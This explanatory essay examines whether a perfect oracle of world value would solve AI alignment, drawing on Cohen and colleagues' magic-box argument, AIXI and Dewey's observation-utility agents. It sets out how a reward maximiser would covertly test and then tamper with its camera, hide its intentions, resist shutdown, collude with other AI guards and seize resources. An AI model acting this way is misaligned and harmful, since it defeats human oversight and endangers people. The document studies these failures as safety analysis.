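# Would a Perfect Measure of How Good the World Is Solve AI Alignment?

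## What does the thought experiment suppose, and what does it leave open?

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial agents that do what their builders intend. Part of the problem is that people disagree about what is good, struggle to write down what they want, and often measure it badly. To see how much of the problem this accounts for, suppose someone had an oracle, a device that always correctly reports how good the world is. A developer could connect an AI system to it and have the system act to raise the oracle's reading. Would that system be aligned, and if not, what would still be missing?

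### The box, the camera and the agent

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) based an argument about advanced AI on such a device, which they also described for general readers in The Conversation. In their version, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and an agent picks actions to make the number as high as possible. They conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would end up pursuing the number that reaches the camera, though only under several assumptions.

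In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains that the box's number is a fraction of how good the world could be, so a 1 would mean the best attainable world. Character-recognition software turns the camera's image into a figure that the agent's program can use. The box sets aside the worry that any real attempt to report how good the world is might contain flaws, which would cause their own problems. Without a box, Cohen pictures the ultimate use of this kind of AI as a person at a computer who keeps entering how happy they are with the state of the world, while the machine tries to improve it by that person's standards. That person can misjudge the state of the world, whereas the box is accurate by stipulation.

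The thought experiment includes a camera because a physical system has to carry information to the agent about whatever people want it to optimise. This applies to economic statistics sent over the internet as well as to a number on a box. Cohen's objection to simply telling the agent to make the world better was that an agent's program takes in observations and puts out actions, and nobody had shown convincingly where such an instruction would enter the rule that selects the actions. Language models now act on written instructions, which makes this objection sound dated. But Cohen's broader point still holds, because the models learned to do so through training, part of which uses reward, and during training some signal had to travel from the world into the machine.

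### Reward, utility and AIXI

The agent in the story is a reinforcement learner, a program that learns from experience which actions bring it the most reward. Cohen and colleagues trace this problem to 1933, when the pathologist William Thompson asked how to assign two untested treatments to a series of patients to cure as many as possible. Choosing a treatment is the action, and a cured patient is the reward. The doctor does not know which treatment works better and has to find out while treating patients.

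Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes the general form as a cycle in which the agent takes an action and the environment sends back an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. With the magic box, the agent might order a shipment of fertiliser. The world changes a little, the display moves from 0.612 to 0.613, and the software passes 0.613 to the agent as its reward. Programmers can give a chess program the rules of chess, but nobody has a program for the real world, as Cohen remarked, so this agent must work out from past cycles how its actions affect the number.

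In Thompson's problem, a cure is recorded exactly when one occurs. In other problems the record can be wrong, so we need to distinguish a reward from a utility function. A reward is the number that the agent receives and its algorithm uses to choose or reinforce actions. A utility function is a rule that assigns a value to each possible history or world, whether or not anyone observes it. Suppose a flood destroys a town while the camera is faulty and keeps sending yesterday's picture of the box. A utility function that counts the townspeople's welfare gives this world a lower value at once, but the reward doesn't change.

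Much of the theory does not separate utility from reward. Marcus Hutter's 2000 paper introducing the AIXI model, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, defines a system's utility as the sum of its future credits, or rewards. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis goes further and holds that all goals and purposes can be well thought of as the maximisation of a reward signal. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count this among the field's dogmas in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. Even if the hypothesis is true, it concerns what a designer can express with rewards. It doesn't cover what happens if the agent can change the rewards in a way the designer did not have in mind.

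AIXI, the idealised agent of this kind, starts from every environment that a computer program could generate. At each cycle it discards the programs whose output does not match its observations and rewards so far. Each additional bit of length halves a remaining program's weight, so simpler worlds count for more. For each course of action, AIXI calculates the total future reward under every remaining program, allowing for what it will learn along the way, and takes the weighted average. It then begins the course with the highest average.

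Suppose, for example, that only two programs fit AIXI's observations so far, and one is two bits longer than the other. The shorter program gets a weight of 4/5 and the longer one 1/5. One plan would bring a total reward of 5 in the shorter program's world and nothing in the other, for a weighted average of 4. A second plan would bring 3 and 9, for an average of 4.2, so AIXI chooses the second plan.

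No computer could run this procedure in full. According to Hutter, AIXI is only "limit-computable", meaning that a program can approximate its choices better and better, but there is no general way to tell when the approximation has settled. A cut-down version did learn tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. AIXI is useful here because, if it goes wrong when its reward comes from a perfect oracle, the cause can't be a shortage of computing power or a poor method of learning.

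One could also keep AIXI's reasoning and change its aim. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace the sum of rewards with a much wider class of utility functions, partly because alignment may require a goal that users can specify separately. But these functions take only the history of the agent's actions and perceptions as input. If the flooded world and the dry world would leave the agent with exactly the same history, none of these functions can rank one above the other.

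### What a perfect report grants

Calling the measure perfect assumes that there is a fact about how good the world is, that this fact fits on one scale, and that the report is never wrong at its source. The scale has to be more than a ranking. An agent that averages rewards values an even chance of 0.2 or 0.8 the same as a certain 0.5, which makes sense only if the distances between the numbers are meaningful. The assumption of accuracy at the source is fairly modest. It covers the display on the box, but not the camera, the character-recognition software, the cable or the memory that holds the result.

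Some philosophers would deny the first two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008), Philippa Foot argued that calling something simply good is shorthand for calling it good for some person, and Richard Kraut and Christine Korsgaard hold that nothing can be good without being good for someone. *In defence of good simpliciter* replies that the sceptics' arguments all fail. Joseph Raz challenged the single scale by comparing a career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, but they don't seem equal either, because a slightly improved legal career would still not be better than the musical one. Opponents answer that the comparison is vague or that we don't know enough to make it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. Ruth Chang regards such options as "on a par". According to an interview, Cherwell's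 *Ruth Chang* (2026), forcing a ranking on them distorts value, and acting on that distortion at scale becomes AI misalignment.

If Chang is right, no single number could correctly measure how good the world is. The thought experiment deliberately supposes a box that gives a correct number anyway, so if an agent with the box still goes wrong, the cause must be something other than an incorrect measure.

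Oracles can also differ in what they can report on. The magic box is a meter that reports only how good the actual world is now. An evaluator would take a description of any possible world or future and return its true value. For example, people might have a plan to dam a river but not have started work. The meter shows 0.61 today, but that reading doesn't show how good the plan is. To find out from the meter alone, they would have to build the dam and watch the reading. It might rise when the power comes on and fall twenty years later, when the delta downstream has lost its supply of silt and begins to wash away. An agent that has to decide beforehand can only predict these readings from earlier ones.

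With an evaluator, the agent can assess the dam before anyone builds it. The agent describes the next century with and without the dam, then compares the two numbers the evaluator returns. But the evaluator scores the future as the agent describes it, so if the agent leaves out the silt, the score is correct for a future that won't happen.

There are four ways to connect an agent to an oracle:

1. As a reward. The agent predicts the readings it will receive under each plan and picks the plan with the highest expected total, as AIXI does.
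2. As a judge of plans. The agent predicts what each plan would lead to and submits the prediction to an evaluator, so that the choice does not depend on what any display will show later. Agents that score predicted futures in this way are called observation-utility agents.
3. As evidence. The agent starts out unsure what is valuable, spreads its probability over many utility functions, and shifts that probability as readings come in.
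4. As a training signal. A training process adjusts a system's internal parameters so that behaviour which went with high readings becomes more likely. The finished system may never receive another reading.

In the first three cases, a designer decides how the agent will use the reading and writes that into its decision rule. In the fourth, nobody writes such a rule, so researchers have to discover what the trained system pursues.

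### Inside and outside the world

All four arrangements look different depending on whether the agent is outside its world or part of it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains this with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He observes the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, and he is clever enough to hold all of it in his head. Nothing in the game can alter his brain, so he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She has no clearly defined input and output channels, and she is smaller than her world, so she cannot store a complete model of it. She can reason about herself and change herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. Because Emmy is an embedded agent, events in the world can change her sensors, her code and the channel that brings her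 reward.

AIXI is an agent like Alexei. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that it treats its own policy as fixed, something that no event in the environment can overwrite. AIXI also fits the real world badly for a mathematical reason. It considers only environments up to a certain level of computability, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI itself lies beyond that level. AIXI therefore cannot consider a world that contains another AIXI.

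Attempts at repair have produced partial models of an agent like Emmy, but no settled theory. The one that Wyeth and Hutter praise most, reflective AIXI, enlarges the set of possible environments to include the agent itself, but it still assumes unlimited computation. They also analysed the most direct repair, an agent that models its own actions and its perceptions as the output of one process. They proved that in an environment that only echoes each action back, the probability this agent assigns to the actual sequence of echoes falls towards zero for some sequences of actions. They do not know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence.

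An agent that stands outside its environment can still cover the magic box's camera, because the box, the camera and the cable are all part of the environment that its actions affect. But it cannot represent an event that changes its own program or memory. An embedded agent has to account for such changes as well as for interference with the camera.

### Where the remaining difficulty could lie

Demski and Garrabrant treat alignment as a form of delegation, in which a human builds a more capable system and needs to be able to trust it with the human's goals. In one of their examples, which is close to the magic box, AIXI's programmers press a button to reward the agent whenever it does something they like. This can fail in two ways. The programmers may specify value wrongly, rewarding the wrong things because they do not know what they want or do not recognise it when they see it. Or the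 agent may take control of the button, since this brings more reward than working out what the programmers had in mind. This second failure arises because the agent can affect the physical process that delivers the reward signal.

When fallible people press the button, both faults can be present at once, and it may be hard to tell which of them caused a particular bad behaviour. A perfect oracle removes the first fault from the reading itself, but that fault may reappear elsewhere, for instance in the descriptions an agent submits to an evaluator. Some of the trouble may also come from neither fault.

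Opinions on the second fault have changed. In 2012 Hutter guessed that a robot run by AIXI would probably not hack its own reward system, because doing so would lead to its death and so to little reward in the long run. The same list of open questions, though, included the possibility that it would manipulate or threaten its teacher. Ten years later Hutter co-authored the magic-box paper.

The oracle solves alignment if someone could describe an agent that uses it, whose actions raise the true value of the world as far as its knowledge allows, and which keeps acting that way once it can alter the oracle, the camera or itself. A high reading is not enough, because a covered camera can produce one, and neither is good conduct from an agent too weak to interfere with the signal. Demski and Garrabrant ask for a solution that still works when people delegate to a system smarter than themselves.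 They call the goal "stable pointers to what we value", meaning references to value that give the agent no incentive to tamper with whatever they point at. An agent can pass this test and still make honest mistakes, such as damming the river because nobody knew about the silt. Better forecasting would have prevented that harm, but it would not help with an agent whose plans aim at the picture in the camera, and it might well make that agent more effective.

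## Why would an agent shown the true value pursue the number instead?

An agent like AIXI needs a theory of where its rewards come from in order to predict them. Suppose such an agent has watched the magic box through its camera for a year. It has ordered fertiliser and advised on dams, and nobody has touched the camera. Cohen and colleagues base their argument on what the agent could and could not have learned in that year.

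### Two explanations of the same rewards

At least two hypotheses fit all the rewards so far. The distal hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera sees. "Distal" means far from the agent's own computation, and "proximal" means near it. Cohen took the words from the problem of distal content, the problem of explaining why a perception is about a tree, for example, and not about the light that reaches the eye from the tree.

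All year the camera recorded whatever the box displayed, so both hypotheses predicted every reward correctly. To compare two hypotheses, a rational agent multiplies its initial odds by the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by the probability under the other. Here that ratio is 1, so the odds stay the same however many readings the agent sees.

The box's accuracy doesn't help, because it concerns the link between the world and the display, while the two hypotheses disagree about the link between the display and the reward. If the box sometimes made mistakes, an agent with other information about the world could at least find out whether its rewards followed the state of the world or the display. A perfect box rules out this test because the world and the display always agree. But the camera's reading can still differ from both, however accurate the box is. Cohen and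 colleagues call this a "fundamental ambiguity in the data about its goal".

The same ambiguity arises without any rewards. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* describes a teacher who shows an AI objects through a webcam and classifies each as a strawberry or not. The teacher means the fruit that caused the picture, but the AI only receives pixels and could just as well learn that a strawberry is a certain arrangement of them.

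### The sheet of paper

The agent can test the two hypotheses by making the number the camera sees differ from the one on the box. In the three researchers' version in The Conversation, the agent puts a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera, then checks its reward.

| Situation | Box displays | Camera sees | Distal prediction | Proximal prediction | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
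| Before the fertiliser | 0.612 | 0.612 | 0.612 | 0.612 | 0.612 |
| After the fertiliser | 0.613 | 0.613 | 0.613 | 0.613 | 0.613 |
| Paper marked "1" in front of the camera | 0.613 | 1 | 0.613 | 1 | 1 |

After the test, the agent remembers a reward that matched the camera, not the box. AIXI would discard every program that had predicted 0.613. An agent that allows for occasional glitches would reach nearly the same conclusion. Suppose it started with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the distal hypothesis, and thought that hypothesis gave only a one-in-a-million chance of receiving a 1 at that moment. The odds would then be 1,000 to 1 in favour of the proximal hypothesis.

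The test could not have refuted the proximal hypothesis. That would require the reward to follow the display while the camera saw something else, but information from the display reaches the agent only through the camera. Engineers could also run a cable straight from the box, but then the reward would depend on what arrived through the camera and the cable, and the agent could interfere with both. In another summary of their argument, Cohen and colleagues write that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent", where the referent is what the message is about. The agent may conclude that people were pleased by the sending of the reward itself, and nothing it observes can prove this wrong.

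The agent's program maximises the number it receives and doesn't distinguish real rewards from other numbers, so the 1 on the paper counts as a reward even if an observer would disagree. The agent could add an exception to the distal hypothesis, so that the reward equals the number on the box unless something is blocking the camera. This amended hypothesis fits the test result, but like the proximal hypothesis, it predicts a reward of 1 whenever the camera sees a 1, so the agent would choose the same plans under either.

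There are more steps after the camera. Cohen mentions the hypothesis that the reward equals the number sent down a wire after the software has processed the image, and one could go further, to the memory cell that stores the result. An agent could test the camera against the wire in the same way, by changing the signal in the wire. Whichever step it settles on, it is aiming at part of the machinery that reports on the world.

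*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) gives an earlier version of the argument that reaches this point more directly. AIXI's hypotheses include one in which its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. This hypothesis is true, so it will probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs. If there is then some way to take over the world and set the reward to its maximum, AIXI will find and use it. The magic-box argument explains how an agent would arrive at the true hypothesis, which predicts no better than its rival until something comes between the box and the camera.

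The three researchers called this behaviour "just the correct way for a reward maximizer to behave". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) instead treats reward tampering as a failure of learning, a kind of goal misgeneralisation in which a system learns a goal that seems right in training but later turns out to be wrong. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen used that term for almost the opposite fault. He applied it to agents that are not open-minded enough to consider the truth, such as a game-player that has always found a star on the right of the screen and keeps going right even when the star has moved.

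Much of this depends on the standard of comparison. The agent with the paper has learned the wrong goal by the standard of what people wanted, but its goal matches what its algorithm maximises. But more varied experience should correct the game-player, since it will sometimes find the star on the left. It would not correct the agent with the paper, because seeing the camera and the box disagree is what convinces that agent that its reward depends on the camera. Cohen also dislikes the term "specification gaming", which suggests that people could have avoided the problem by specifying the reward more carefully, though the magic box leaves nothing more to specify.

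### What the argument assumes

Cohen and his co-authors rest their conclusion on six assumptions about a sufficiently advanced agent. In plain words, they are:

1. **The agent is good at thinking up explanations.** It can explain how its environment works, including where reward comes from, at least as well as a person can. This means it will think of the proximal hypothesis.
2. **It plans rationally under uncertainty.** It weighs what an experiment would teach it against what the experiment would cost. This gives it a reason to run a test.
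3. **It has no large bias against the proximal hypothesis.** With a large enough bias, it would think of the proximal hypothesis and dismiss it without a test.
4. **A test is possible and cheap.** Otherwise a rational agent might prefer to stay uncertain.
5. **What theory doesn't rule out is probably achievable.** If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough kinds of action open to it can probably do it. What matters here is gaining lasting control over the source of its reward.
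6. **Better players win.** A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker opponent in any game that it is possible to win. People trying to stop the agent would be the weaker opponent.

The first four lead to an agent that runs the test and then pursues the number the camera reads. The last two concern what happens when people object.

Cohen defends the first assumption with the example of an agent that plays a series of video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to spend the first few plays of each game guessing what earns points and testing its guesses, which is a way of forming hypotheses about where reward comes from. Similarly, an agent treating a depressed patient would be unlikely to do better than a human therapist if it were worse at thinking of possible causes for the depression. Cohen accepts that a system with one narrow task may do it well without any theory of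 reward. His argument is about agents that have to learn what is wanted as they go.

Cohen lists rational planning as an assumption, though it may seem obvious, because he has designed a deliberately pessimistic agent that lacks it. He doubts that ordinary progress in reinforcement learning would produce such an agent by accident.

### When is the test worth running?

Suppose the agent considers the distal hypothesis 1,000 times as likely as the proximal one. It therefore gives the proximal hypothesis a probability of 1/1,001. By improving the world it expects to earn a reward of 0.7 per step. If the proximal hypothesis is true, it could show the camera a 1 instead and gain another 0.3 per step. The test costs 1 unit of reward in lost work, and its result is decisive. With *H* steps left, the expected net gain from testing is

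*H* × 0.3 / 1,001 − 1.

With a horizon of 5 steps, the expected benefit is about 0.0015, so the agent would lose almost the whole unit and should not try. With a horizon of 1,000,000 steps, the expected benefit is about 299.7 and the net gain is 298.7. The agent breaks even at 1,001/0.3, or about 3,337 steps, which is about 56 minutes at one step per second.

So the agent runs the test even when it is 99.9 per cent sure that it will find nothing, because it has a long time to use the answer. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen said testing would be pointless if one hypothesis were a billion times likelier than the other and the agent cared only about its next five rewards. With the other figures unchanged, odds of a billion to one raise the break-even point to about 3.3 billion steps, or 106 years at one step per second. An agent that gives little weight to later rewards effectively has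 a short horizon, and Cohen accepts that it might not run the test.

The weakest figure in the calculation is the 1 unit the agent gives up to run the test, because it leaves out the danger of discovery. If someone catches the agent holding paper in front of its own camera and switches it off, it loses everything it would have earned. This loss grows with the horizon just as the benefit does, so a long horizon no longer guarantees that the test is worth running. With the same odds and rewards, it is worth running only if the chance that it leads to a shutdown is below about 1 in 2,300.

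Whether a clever agent could stay under that limit depends on its surroundings. Cohen thinks it usually could. Anyone who disagrees must claim that none of the agent's possible plans includes an experiment that sacrifices little and goes unnoticed, and he puts the burden of proof on them. The agent may not even have to run an experiment. Suppose a smudge on the lens makes the software read 0.613 as 0.618, and the agent later finds the correct figure in a maintenance log. It then has the evidence that the test with the paper would have produced, without giving anything up or taking a risk.

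If no test were possible, the agent would remain unsure. Cohen thinks it would act on both hypotheses at once, putting a 1 in front of the camera and protecting it while also using vast resources to raise the number on the box. Since each number can reach at most 1, neither aim would overwhelm the other. That would be much better for people, even though the agent would still have tampered with the camera.

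### From covering the camera to guarding it

A sheet of paper would not get the agent a reward of 1 for long, because someone would notice it, take it away and probably turn the agent off. So Cohen expects an agent that plans well to avoid small acts of tampering and do nothing that looks bad until people can no longer stop it.

One of the interviewers at Hear This Idea objected that an agent able to take over the world could surely do something much easier, such as changing the memory cell that holds its reward. Cohen replied that this would not be enough under any hypothesis. An agent that set the cell to its maximum today would still predict that people might shut it down tomorrow. To get the maximum reward permanently, it would have to change the cell and also prevent anyone from changing it back, cutting the power or running a different program on the machine.

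Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, make a similar point about ordinary feedback. If people tell an advanced AI system to maximise its reward but sometimes withhold that reward, the system has a strong incentive to take control of the reward away from them if it can. Trainers correct mistakes by withholding reward, so the method itself creates this incentive. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues also think tests on sufficiently capable agents are unlikely to reveal the danger.

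Cohen offered British MPs a comparison with training animals (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). A dog learns to do what earns it treats, but if it finds the treat cupboard, it can help itself. If someone went into the woods to train a bear with a bag of treats, the bear would probably take the bag by force. In both cases, the method works only while the animal can't take over the supply.

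Even with a reasonably safe camera, the agent would keep working to protect it, because any further reduction in risk raises its expected reward. Suppose it expects maximum reward for the next million years, with a one-in-a-million chance that something goes wrong and it gets nothing. At one unit of reward per second, cutting this risk to one in ten million adds about 28 million units of expected reward. People count using energy as a drawback, but this agent does so only if the energy would have protected the camera better in some other use.

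The researchers wrote in The Conversation that more energy can always reduce the risk from asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans. The agent would want to use all the available energy to build a fortress around its camera, so people would have to compete with it "for every joule of usable energy on Earth". People need some of that energy to grow food.

Using other AI systems as guards wouldn't necessarily help. If the guards also maximise reward, Cohen argues, an advanced agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them if they don't interfere. He sees no reason why they would refuse. Two evenly matched agents could also reach an agreement, because a defence against comets would protect both their reward channels.

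An agent convinced of the distal hypothesis might also seek power, to make sure that things went well. But it would aim to raise the number on the box, which by stipulation rises only when the world gets better. So with the magic box, the danger comes from the agent's power together with its choice of target.

The argument is hard to check on weaker systems. An agent could be clever enough to see the value of a test but too weak to keep control of the camera if people resisted. If it also foresaw being shut down, it would behave well, as would an agent convinced of the distal hypothesis. Cohen doubted that moderately advanced agents would cause smaller disasters in the same way, because an agent that did anything suspicious without taking over would be switched off.

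### How large a bias would protect people?

The argument depends heavily on the third assumption, that the agent has no large bias against the proximal hypothesis. Cohen thinks some earlier writing on AI risk wrongly supposed that a reinforcement learner would consider only something like the proximal hypothesis. He agrees that an agent may well consider the distal one too, and even favour it at first, but the assumption rules out only a large initial bias towards it.

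In AIXI, each extra bit halves a program's weight, so odds of 1,000 to 1 mean that the proximal program is about ten bits longer than the distal one. Each further bit roughly doubles the horizon needed to make the test worthwhile. If the difference were forty bits, the size of five characters of ordinary text, and the other figures stayed the same, that horizon would be about 3.7 trillion steps, or 116,000 years at one step per second.

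An agent that has only ever played chess probably has a much larger bias than that. Its distal hypothesis is that the world is a chessboard and reward comes from winning. Its proximal hypothesis has to describe a planet, a computer on that planet simulating a game of chess, and a memory cell that records who won. Cohen agrees that such an agent would take the distal hypothesis for granted. It would also struggle to run a test, since it would have to use its pawn moves to send a message to the people watching.

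Cohen doesn't find the chess player very reassuring. It is safe because it knows nothing about the world outside the board, and most valuable work requires such knowledge. An agent that already has to understand cameras and computers needs to add little to its description of the world to describe the proximal hypothesis, because it only has to point to a different object in it.

People can sometimes turn a real problem into a small artificial world. Cohen's examples are AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and AlphaTensor, which searches for faster ways to multiply matrices. But he expects advanced agents to become better than people at spotting such problems, and their owners would then have little reason to keep them inside a small world.

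He also argues that a large bias would make an agent less capable. An agent that dismissed a reasonable hypothesis about rewards without evidence would probably do the same elsewhere and make mistakes as a result. This is a good reason not to expect a protective bias to appear by accident in a very capable system. It is less convincing against a bias that designers deliberately add and limit to this one question.

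#### Marking false rewards as invalid

The trainers could teach the agent such a bias by holding up sheets of paper in front of the camera themselves and pressing a button each time to tell the agent that this reward doesn't count. Luca, an interviewer at Hear This Idea, suggested something like this to Cohen.

Cohen answered that the proximal hypothesis can be revised to say that reward equals the number the camera sees unless someone presses the button. The revised hypothesis can assign any reward, such as zero, to the times when someone does press it, because the agent then receives no valid reward that could contradict it. All the training examples fit this version. If the agent later holds up a sheet of paper itself and nobody presses the button, the reward will match the paper, and the distal hypothesis will fail as before. The trainers have also given the agent a reason to keep people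 away from the button.

The proposal does help, as Cohen acknowledged, because it makes the proximal hypothesis longer without changing the distal one. If the clause about the button took twenty bits to describe, the proximal hypothesis would become about a million times less likely relative to the distal one, and the break-even horizon in the earlier calculation would grow from under an hour to 111 years. Cohen said that changes like this might make the proximal hypothesis so complicated that an agent never considered it, and that he would like people to study whether this could work.

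This has two problems. One clause covers all the presses, so pressing the button a thousand times adds no more to the hypothesis than pressing it a few times, and the trainers would have to keep inventing different kinds of marking. The clause may also be very short for an agent that already knows what buttons are for.

The interviewers also raised the more obvious remedy of tamper-proof wires and a metal cage around the equipment. Cohen replied that he already assumes interference is very hard. In his account, the agent has to take over the world to interfere.

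#### Agents that have learned from human text

Many current AI systems start from a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing, which changes the third assumption in a way that mostly supports Cohen's argument. That writing includes a lot about cameras, faulty sensors and people who tamper with their meters. An agent that planned with such a model would already predict that a camera with paper in front of it sends a picture of the paper, so it would hardly need to run the test. Cohen expects advanced agents to use pre-trained models of the world as components, and gives this as a reason to expect no large bias against the proximal hypothesis.

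Human writing also contains plenty of evidence about what people want from their instruments. A pre-trained model could easily predict that whoever set up the magic box wanted a better world and would be horrified by a sheet of paper with a 1 on it. But a reward maximiser chooses its plans by predicting reward, not people's wishes, so it could understand the builders perfectly and still cover the camera. Pre-training on text might protect people by giving a system some aim other than reward, and critics of the argument deny that trained agents necessarily seek reward. A system with another aim is not a reward maximiser, so the question of which of the two hypotheses it would favour doesn't arise.

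Even a strong bias may favour the wrong hypothesis about what reward means. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen described a chatbot assistant that is completely convinced that reward means hearing the user say "perfect, that's great". The words reach it through a microphone, and it can arrange for the microphone to pick them up without pleasing anybody. To protect people, the bias would have to favour the hypothesis that reward means the user's actual satisfaction, over any sign of it.

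### Cohen's own estimates

Shortly after the magic-box paper appeared, Cohen gave a probability that each of the six assumptions would fail. Each figure was the share of very advanced agents for which the assumption would not hold, supposing that at least ten groups were running such agents and not trying to avoid the assumptions. He deliberately chose figures generous to optimists and warned readers not to take them as close to his real beliefs.

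| Assumption | Share of agents for which it fails | Cohen's generous estimate of the chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Good at thinking up explanations | at least 5% | 10% |
| 2. Rational planning under uncertainty | at least 40%, 80% or 90% | 40%, 10% or 5% |
| 3. No large bias against the proximal hypothesis | at least 35%, 75% or 90% | 25%, 10% or 3% |
| 4. A possible and cheap test | at least 30%, 70% or 90% | 30%, 10% or 3% |
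| 5. What theory doesn't rule out is probably achievable | at least 10% | 15% |
| 6. Better players win | at least 1% | 5% |

In the third row, for example, Cohen gives up to a 25 per cent chance that at least 35 per cent of these agents have a large bias against the proximal hypothesis. He therefore allows that many advanced agents might be harmless. But he gives at most a 10 per cent chance that every dangerously capable agent run by careless groups would violate at least one of the six assumptions, and he thinks a single agent that satisfied all six could kill everyone.

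These numbers are Cohen's own judgement and aren't based on any experiment. His critics would disagree most with the first row. Cohen counts the objection that agents won't try to maximise reward as a denial of the first assumption, because an agent uninterested in reward would have no reason to ask where it comes from. He sees only a 10 per cent chance that this assumption fails for at least one agent in twenty. Someone who believes that training usually produces agents with other aims would expect it to fail for most agents.

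## Does it help to judge plans with the oracle instead of predicting its output?

The agent with the sheet of paper chooses plans by predicting the number it will receive later. A designer could instead have the agent use the oracle to score the predicted outcome of each plan before acting, then carry out the plan with the best score. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, compared the two kinds of agent. He argued that reward maximisers will often work against people, because high reward is not what people want, and he proposed agents that maximise a utility function instead.

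### Two rules for choosing an action

Dewey's reward maximiser chooses its next action by this rule:

*y*ₖ = argmax Σ (*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ) × *P*(*yx*≤ₘ | *yx*<ₖ *y*ₖ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- *k* is the present step, and *m* is the last step the agent plans for.
- *y*ₖ is the action the agent takes now. Each action brings a perception *x*, which includes a reward *r*.
- *yx*<ₖ is the record of everything the agent has done and perceived so far, and *yx*≤ₘ is the complete record up to step *m*.
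- *P* is the probability of that complete record, given the past and the present action.
- Σ adds up the results for every way the record could continue, and argmax picks the action with the largest total.

The observation-utility agent's rule differs in one term:

*y*ₖ = argmax Σ *U*(*yx*≤ₘ) × *P*(*yx*≤ₘ | *yx*<ₖ *y*ₖ)

*U* is the agent's current utility function. It takes a complete record and returns a single number, which replaces the sum of the rewards. Both agents can use the same *P*, so they can make the same predictions about what each plan would lead to, including what the box would display.

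Suppose the magic box is accurate until someone tampers with it, and the agent has found a way to rewrite it to always show a 1. The agent has time for one plan and looks ahead to one reading.

| Plan | What the box will show | True value of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cure a disease | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Rewrite the box | 1 | 0.1 |

The reward maximiser compares 0.8 with 1 and rewrites the box. If *U* returns the true value, the observation-utility agent compares 0.8 with 0.1 and cures the disease. Like the reward maximiser, it predicts that the rewritten box would show a 1, but it doesn't use that number in its calculation.

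The two agents also respond differently to security. Suppose the rewrite sometimes fails, and when it does, the engineers disconnect the agent and it gets no reward. The reward maximiser will try the rewrite unless the chance of failure is above 20 per cent. A good lock might deter it for a while, but a more capable agent could bring the chance of failure back below 20 per cent. The observation-utility agent prefers the cure with or without a lock. If a failed attempt would leave the world at 0.6, the rewrite is worth between 0.1 and 0.6 to this agent, depending on the lock, and the cure is worth 0.8.

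#### Any agent fits the second rule

Writing an agent in observation-utility form doesn't make it safe, because, as Dewey pointed out, any agent can be written this way. For any program, we can define *U* as 1 for a record in which every action is the one that program would have taken, and 0 for every other record. An agent that maximises this *U* behaves exactly like the program.

The reward maximiser also fits this form. In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch developed a version of AIXI that has a utility function in place of rewards, and noted that the utility of a record can always be set equal to the rewards in it. With that choice of *U*, the rewrite scores 1 and the cure 0.8, so the agent rewrites the box. Heinisch still considered utility functions the safer approach, but a strictly harder one, because someone has to supply the right function in advance.

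Dewey could describe how reward maximisers behave as a class, but observation-utility agents have no characteristic behaviour because the class includes every possible agent. Any protection his proposal offers therefore depends on the particular utility function. In the thought experiment, we already have the right one, but an engineer would have to find it.

#### Why a meter is not enough

The function also has to be an evaluator, because it must score the world with the cure and the world with the rewritten box before either exists. An agent that had only a meter and chose plans by predicting the meter's later readings would be a reward maximiser.

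The agent might ask what today's meter, unaltered, would show if someone could carry it into that future. The answer for the rewrite would be 0.1, which is correct. But to find it, the agent would have to apply the meter's workings to a world that so far exists only as a description, and a device that can do that is an evaluator. The agent could also study past readings to learn what makes the world better, but then it would be using them as evidence about value.

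### Using a function and mentioning it

Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. "Rome is old" uses the word to talk about a city, while "'Rome' has four letters" mentions the word itself. Abram Demski applies this distinction to the two agents. The observation-utility agent uses the function that computes value by running it on predicted futures. The reward maximiser only mentions the function. Its model of the world includes a device that produces numbers, and it plans to get high numbers from that device.

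On this account, moving the box somewhere safer doesn't help. The designers could build it into the agent's casing, make it intelligent enough to work out what rewards people would want to give, and have it punish any attempt to modify it. A reward maximiser that understood all this would still gain by taking control of the box, and the designers would be relying on the box to outwit the agent. If the agent instead uses the box to evaluate its plans, the plan to modify the box scores 0.1, and the agent has no reason to pursue it.

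This change solves what Demski calls the easy problem of wireheading, in which the designers have the right function but have connected the agent to it badly. In the hard problem, nobody can give the agent the function, so the designers have to refer to it indirectly, for example as "whatever these people value". The agent may then change what the description refers to. If a drug made people want nothing except more of the drug, an agent with the goal of giving people what they want could do very well by handing it out. It could do this even if it scored its plans exactly as Dewey proposed, because the drug changes the values that its utility function refers to.

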